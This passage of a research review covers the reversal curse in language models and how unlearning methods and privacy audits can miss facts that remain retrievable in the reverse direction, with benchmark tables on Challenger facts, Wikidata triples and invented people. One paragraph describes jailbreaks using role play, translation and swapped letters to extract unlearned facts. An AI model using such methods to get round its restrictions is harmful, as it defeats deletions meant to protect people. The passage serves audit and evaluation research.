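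Across the models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). This figure is less impressive if most models either solved the task or failed it, since two separate clusters can produce a high R² even when the measures are only loosely related within each. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, but the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. The researchers suggest that an edit has to come early enough to change a person's representation while the model is still building it.

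### Why the families are easier than isolated facts

Kim and colleagues describe the reversal curse as an artifact of how models encode knowledge, not an inherent limit. Their successful models are good evidence that next-token transformers can learn to reverse facts, but the family data makes reversal much easier to learn.

A question about Julian Scott Wall's mother contains the family name, which narrows the answer to ten people, or to three mothers if the model knows who has children. The title of an invented film doesn't narrow down who directed it.

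Every family tree also has the same structure. A model could learn each person's place in it and then use the complete families to infer which place is the mother's. This would explain why matrices fitted on some families worked on others, which requires the vectors to contain something that people in different families have in common. Such a model would infer "Ebony's son is Julian" in either direction from what it has learned about the two people, rather than storing it as a separate fact.

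Finally, each family's facts appear together in one document, and the researchers shuffled them into 1,000 different orders. Ebony's name often comes after Julian's, so the model practices producing it there, although for the test families it never practices answering a question about the mother. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must learn to produce A before it can reverse a fact.

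The task still requires some form of reversal, because in the families with missing facts, the remaining relations lead only to spouses, siblings and children. No chain of facts, taken in the order the model learned them, leads from Julian up to his mother.

Kim and colleagues say they have not looked for this structure in large pretrained models. They doubt that such models use the same geometry for all their knowledge.

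### The same entity as subject and object

To use one stored fact in both directions, a model may need to represent each entity the same way wherever it appears. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) proposes that transformers fail to do this in two ways. The binding problem, a concept from cognitive science and neuroscience, is the question of how a system joins separate pieces of information into a representation of one thing without confusing it with other things.

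One is inconsistency, meaning that a model may represent Tom Cruise differently when he is the subject of a sentence than when he is the object. What it learns about him in one role then doesn't automatically apply in the other. This resembles several explanations of the curse, including the separate input and output vectors in the one-layer proofs and Nanda's distinction between recognising a name and producing it.

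The other is entanglement, which means that the representations of different entities overlap, so that learning about one also changes what the model predicts about others. An invented calculation shows why this could be especially harmful in reverse. Suppose that a stored fact adds 1 to the score of the right answer to a reverse query, and that each of 1,000 other facts adds a random error of about 0.05, positive or negative. The errors partly cancel, but their total is typically about

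0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6

which is larger than the contribution of the right fact. Forward queries suffer from the same interference, but there it raises the training loss, so gradient descent reduces it. Training on forward facts puts no such pressure on errors in the reverse direction.

Wang and Sun report experiments that support both ideas, and they propose a model design based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to predict the representation of a missing part of its input rather than the part itself. When the model learns a fact, it can therefore predict the same kind of vector for B that it forms when it reads B, which reduces the difference between the two roles. They report that this design overcomes the reversal curse, and that it generalises even better with special memory layers that help keep the representations of different entities apart.

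The two parts of the design correspond to the two proposed causes, so its success supports the hypothesis. But a JEPA differs from a language model in other ways that could have contributed. For example, it predicts one vector for an entity instead of producing the name token by token, and long names were a major obstacle for the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues.

Wang and Sun describe their design as the first to break the reversal curse without specialised data augmentation or non-causal masking. Kim and colleagues also used neither, in the usual sense, for their models that could reverse facts, but they trained those models on dense family data with unusually strong weight decay.

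The family experiments offer some independent support for the idea of consistent representations. The bilinear probe uses a single vector for each person, whether that person is the subject or the object, and it worked only in the models that could reverse facts. However, the probe takes this vector from a point where the model has just read the name, so it can't show whether the model uses the same representation when it is about to produce the name.

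### One fact or two entries

For models that learn by masking, the evidence favours two entries for each fact, one for each direction. Jeon and colleagues' theory of masked diffusion has separate terms for the two directions. Y(A,B) measures how strongly B supports the answer A, and Y(B,A) does the same for predicting B from A. Training strengthens Y(A,B) when it hides A and Y(B,A) when it hides B. This explains why Coda-Forno and colleagues' models couldn't produce A or B if training had never hidden it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that an edit made from one side of a statement can fail from the other, which also suggests two entries.

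Separate entries can still influence each other. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, including identity sentences in training causes the reverse block of the matrix to be filled in too, so the model has two entries but learned only one from a stated fact.

Kim and colleagues' successful models come closest to storing a single fact that works in both directions, mainly because an edit in one direction changed the answer in the other. Their explanation of the curse differs in emphasis from the one in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. That paper attributes the curse to the order of the training text and reports that models failed even when they understood the inverse relation. The two explanations are compatible if word order causes the failure for isolated facts, but training on a sufficiently regular set of related facts, with the right settings, lets a model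 build representations that make order less important.

The two groups used different tests on different kinds of model, so their results don't contradict each other. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the states from which a model answers, while Kim and colleagues compared the vectors of the people involved and then edited the weights. Translation, the kind of regular step Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for, failed on most family relations even in models where the bilinear score succeeded. Applying the bilinear probe and the editing test to BERT-style models trained on Simple Reversals would show whether the models' forward and reverse facts are as separate as the distances suggest.

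## Unlearning and knowledge audits tested in both directions

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen knowledge, such as a person's private data, while keeping the rest. If a model stores a fact as two entries, one for each direction, unlearning may remove one and leave the other. An audit that tests only one direction could pass a model that still has the fact.

Most unlearning methods train the model on questions whose answers it should forget, so the gradient argument from the one-layer models also applies to them. Deleting a fact in the forward direction should therefore have little effect on the reverse direction, much as editing weights did.

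### Twenty-five facts about the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a test called SUITE that asks for each fact in several ways. It covers four topics: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts and three kinds of question:

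- **Direct:** "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- **Reverse:** "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- **Indirect:** "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

Every question has 15 variants, and the researchers count a fact as forgotten only if the model answers none of them correctly.

They compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

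- **GradDiff** raises the loss on the unwanted answers and trains normally on answers to keep.
- **NPO** (negative preference optimisation) treats the original answers as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were before.
- **PDU** treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints.
- **RMU** pushes the activations in one layer towards a random direction when the input concerns the topic.
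- **JensUn** trains the model to answer "No idea".
- **JensUn++**, the researchers' own method, trains the model to give a full refusal, even after it has written part of the original answer.

The models first trained on direct questions only, in imitation of an older benchmark called LKF. The researchers then repeated the experiment with SUITE's training data, which includes reverse questions. The table shows the share of the 25 Challenger facts that each model still gave away:

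| Method | Direct-only training: direct | Direct-only training: reverse | SUITE training: direct | SUITE training: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

After direct-only training, an audit with direct questions would have suggested that RMU had removed 24 of the 25 facts, but the model answered the reverse questions correctly for all 25.

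A side experiment suggests why RMU failed. The researchers asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which carmaker produces the Challenger. The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish, but it gave normal-looking answers when they wrote "challenger" with a small c. It had apparently learned to produce gibberish when it saw the capitalised name. A reverse question doesn't contain the name, so it doesn't trigger the gibberish. Indirect questions don't contain it either, and adding them to the direct ones raised the share of facts recovered from the RMU model from 4% to 80%.

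The results for NPO and PDU fit the gradient argument. Both methods trained on questions whose answer was "73 seconds", but never on questions whose answer was "Challenger".

GradDiff and JensUn don't fit it so well, because they left the model able to answer few reverse questions even after direct-only training. They may have suppressed much more than the 25 facts. GradDiff's accuracy on questions the model should still have answered fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. JensUn did less general damage, but its score on questions about the shuttle's history before the disaster fell from 44% to zero. A model that avoids the subject of Challenger will probably not give "Challenger" as an answer either.

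Training on reverse questions helped most methods, though SUITE also has a more detailed set of facts to keep, which may explain some of the improvement. The improvement was inconsistent across topics. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics at once, NPO left no reverse knowledge for Jobs and Spears and 12% for Challenger, but 92% for Salem. GradDiff and PDU also left 92% for Salem.

Reverse questions also exposed more facts than jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The jailbreaks disguised the direct questions with role play, translation into French or Spanish, and swapped letters, but left the requested detail unchanged. After NPO was used to remove all four topics, the model revealed 8% of the facts under jailbreaks and 26% in answer to plain reverse questions.

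### What a correct reverse answer proves

NPO's 92% may overstate how many details the model still knew, because a model can get a question right without knowing the detail it tests. For example, a model that knows about the Challenger accident can answer "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" without knowing the number. The words "broke apart" and "after liftoff" are enough to identify Challenger, since the only other shuttle lost, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth.

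The design makes this problem worse, because the expected answer to every reverse question about a topic is the topic itself. A model that answers "Challenger" to every question about a lost shuttle will get nearly all of them right, and a model that never writes the name will get none. This may be why so many of the reverse scores in the table are close to 0% or 100%.

The scoring rule also rewards guessing. Suppose that a model has forgotten a detail but still guesses the right topic 10% of the time, independently for each of the 15 variants. The chance that at least one guess is right is

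1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

The language model that judges the answers has instructions to reject vague ones, such as "a NASA astronaut" for the commander's name. But the same instructions allow "challenger" as the missing word in a sentence about the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds.

The scores before unlearning also suggest that the reverse questions are easier. Averaged over the four topics, the original Llama model got 71% of the facts right when asked directly and 91% when asked in reverse, compared with 54% and 85% for a Ministral model and 58% and 82% for a Qwen model. Text about a famous event usually names the event before giving the details, so the reversal curse should make the reverse questions harder. Web pages may also state many of these facts in both orders, but that alone wouldn't make the reverse scores higher than the direct ones.

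An auditor could check for guessing by changing the detail. If the model names Challenger just as readily when asked which shuttle broke apart 40 seconds after liftoff, the number played no part in its answer. With access to the model's probabilities, the auditor could calculate

log p(Challenger | 73 seconds) − log p(Challenger | 40 seconds)

and average this difference over several false numbers. A value near zero would mean that the question provides no evidence about the 73 seconds.

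If the unlearning was meant to remove the whole topic, naming Challenger is a failure, whatever clue led the model to guess it. A correct guess at the topic is harmless if the aim was to remove only one detail.

### Inverse questions from a knowledge graph

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, reduce the guessing problem by testing facts about many subjects. Their main test uses Wikidata triples, mostly with relations such as "capital of", where the inverse question has one correct answer. They keep only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning, train on direct questions alone, and test with paraphrases, inverse questions and questions that combine two or three facts.

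The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measure how thoroughly the model forgot, so higher is better. The original model scores close to zero. UL-DPO is a form of preference training, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted answers. NEDS, the researchers' own method, combines NPO with training on up to ten related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Direct questions | Inverse questions |
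|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 |
| UL-DPO | 0.628 | 0.366 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.445 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 |

NPO raised the direct score by 0.561 and the inverse score by 0.113, so only about a fifth of the forgetting carried over to the inverse direction. This is better evidence of one-way deletion than the Challenger results, because the model could answer nearly all the questions in both directions before unlearning and could not rely on one famous name.

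NEDS carried over to reversed questions much better, although it too was trained only on direct questions. Deleting a fact in one direction can therefore affect the other. On facts the model should have kept, NEDS scored 0.698, compared with 0.938 for NPO. But the original model scored only 0.728 on the same facts, so NEDS did little damage to what the model already knew.

WISE had the opposite pattern and forgot more in the inverse direction than in the direct one. An auditor would overrate WISE by asking only inverse questions and NPO by asking only direct ones.

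RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for removing knowledge of prominent people from language models, also includes reversed questions. Peleg and colleagues object that these questions are not tied to specific facts. If so, a correct answer shows that the model retains some information about the person, but not which fact it retains.

### Forgetting a person

Both directions matter for private data, since someone might want to find a person's address from their name or find out who lives at an address. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, point out that data protection laws in Europe and California define personal information by its link to an identifiable individual. They argue that deletion should therefore prevent a model from identifying the person as well as from listing their attributes.

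Their benchmark covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It contains 60 invented people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and written attributes. The researchers fine-tuned models on these profiles and then tried to remove what the models had learned about five of the people. One method, MMUN-Lang, updates only selected weights in the language part of the model.

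To compare directions, they used pairs of a person and an attribute that the model could recall both ways before unlearning. After MMUN-Lang, the models recalled this share of them:

| Model | Attribute from the person | Person from the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 16.67% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 40.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.00% | 60.00% |

The largest model had stopped answering almost all the forward questions but could still name the person more than half the time. Sun and colleagues note that the gap can reverse in other models. The figures come from only five people, so they are rough.

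Some of the surviving answers may never have depended on the profiles. Before learning any profiles, the three models could already answer 14% to 27% of the benchmark's questions about who someone was, perhaps because some of the documents show a name. The comparison between directions does not account for this.

Models can also answer some questions about attributes by guessing. After several versions of the method, models still gave the right medication for a forgotten person 98.67% of the time on average, but the right ID number only 30.67% of the time. For 41 of the 60 people, the correct medication is "None", so a model can usually get it right without knowing anything about the person.

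### Measuring what survives

An audit needs two comparison scores for every kind of question. One is the model's score before unlearning, b, and the other is the score of a model that never learned the facts, g. If the score after unlearning is u, then the share of the learned advantage that survives is

(u − g) / (b − g)

This calculation is possible because the people are invented and the researchers also tested the models before fine-tuning. The table applies the formula to MMUN-Lang. "Attribute" questions ask for a detail about a person, "identity" questions ask who the person is, and "reconstruction" questions require combining several clues, such as a relationship and an attribute.

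| Model and question | Never learned (g) | Before unlearning (b) | After unlearning (u) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, attribute | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% | 39% |
| 4B, identity | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 57% |
| 4B, reconstruction | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 110% |
| 8B, attribute | 8.1% | 98.6% | 14.3% | 7% |
| 8B, identity | 13.6% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 11% |
| 8B, reconstruction | 28.9% | 71.1% | 33.3% | 11% |

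In the 4B model, the method weakened direct access to a person's attributes but did not stop the model from combining clues. The 8B model retained little of what it had learned about these people on either test. Sun and colleagues describe the same pattern there, since the model scored 33.3% on reconstruction and 14.3% on attributes, but a model never trained on these people scored 28.9% on reconstruction. The 8B model also lost much of what it should have kept, with its score on the attributes of the other 55 people falling from 100% to 64%.

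In a fourth kind of question, the model must say whether two pieces of evidence are about the same person, and the correct answer is always yes. The 2B model's score rose from 42.5% to 92.5% for the people it was meant to forget, which the researchers interpret as a greater risk of linking someone's records. But it also rose from 34.1% to 73.6% for the people it was meant to remember, so the model may just have become more inclined to say yes. An audit should include pairs from different people to rule this out.

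For real events, there is usually no otherwise identical model that never read about them, so questions with false details can give a rough estimate of g instead, as in the example of the 40 seconds.

### What a two-way audit should ask

These results suggest four requirements for an audit:

- **Both directions for every fact.** The reverse question should contain no clue to the answer except the detail being tested. "Who has this ID number?" is a better test than a question about a famous accident.
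- **Free recall and multiple choice.** A list of options can bring out a fact that an open question misses, but Lin and colleagues' description-first facts showed the reverse pattern, so neither format is enough alone.
- **Comparison scores for each direction and format.** The baseline for multiple choice follows from the number of options, while the baseline for an open question depends on how easy the answer is to guess.
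- **Several wordings, with separate average and worst-case scores.** The worst case shows whether anyone could extract the fact, and the average shows how easily. A high worst-case score with a low average may be due to lucky guesses.

A model that passes an audit in both directions may still hold the facts it was meant to forget. After unlearning with JensUn++, a Ministral model revealed 0% of these facts in answer to direct, indirect and reverse questions. Peleg and colleagues then trained this model only on facts it was supposed to keep. Afterwards it revealed 21% of the deleted facts in answer to direct or indirect questions and 2% in answer to reverse questions. The training text had not restated the deleted facts, so at least some of them had probably remained in the weights while the model refused to answer. An audit that repeated only the reverse questions after this training would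 have missed most of the facts that the model revealed.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed reverse query that a model never learned a fact. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company trained its model on a private list of names and addresses. The auditor gives the model each address and asks who lives there, and the model can't answer. If every line of the list put the name first, the reversal curse would produce this result even in a model that could recite every address when given the name.

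For the same reason, a reverse query can test unlearning only if the model could answer it beforehand. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models that failed to name anyone from a description would pass a reverse-only audit without any unlearning. Dahal and colleagues avoid this by dropping questions that the model couldn't answer at the start. When the model knows a fact in only one direction, this leaves questions in that direction, which are the ones that can show whether the deletion worked.
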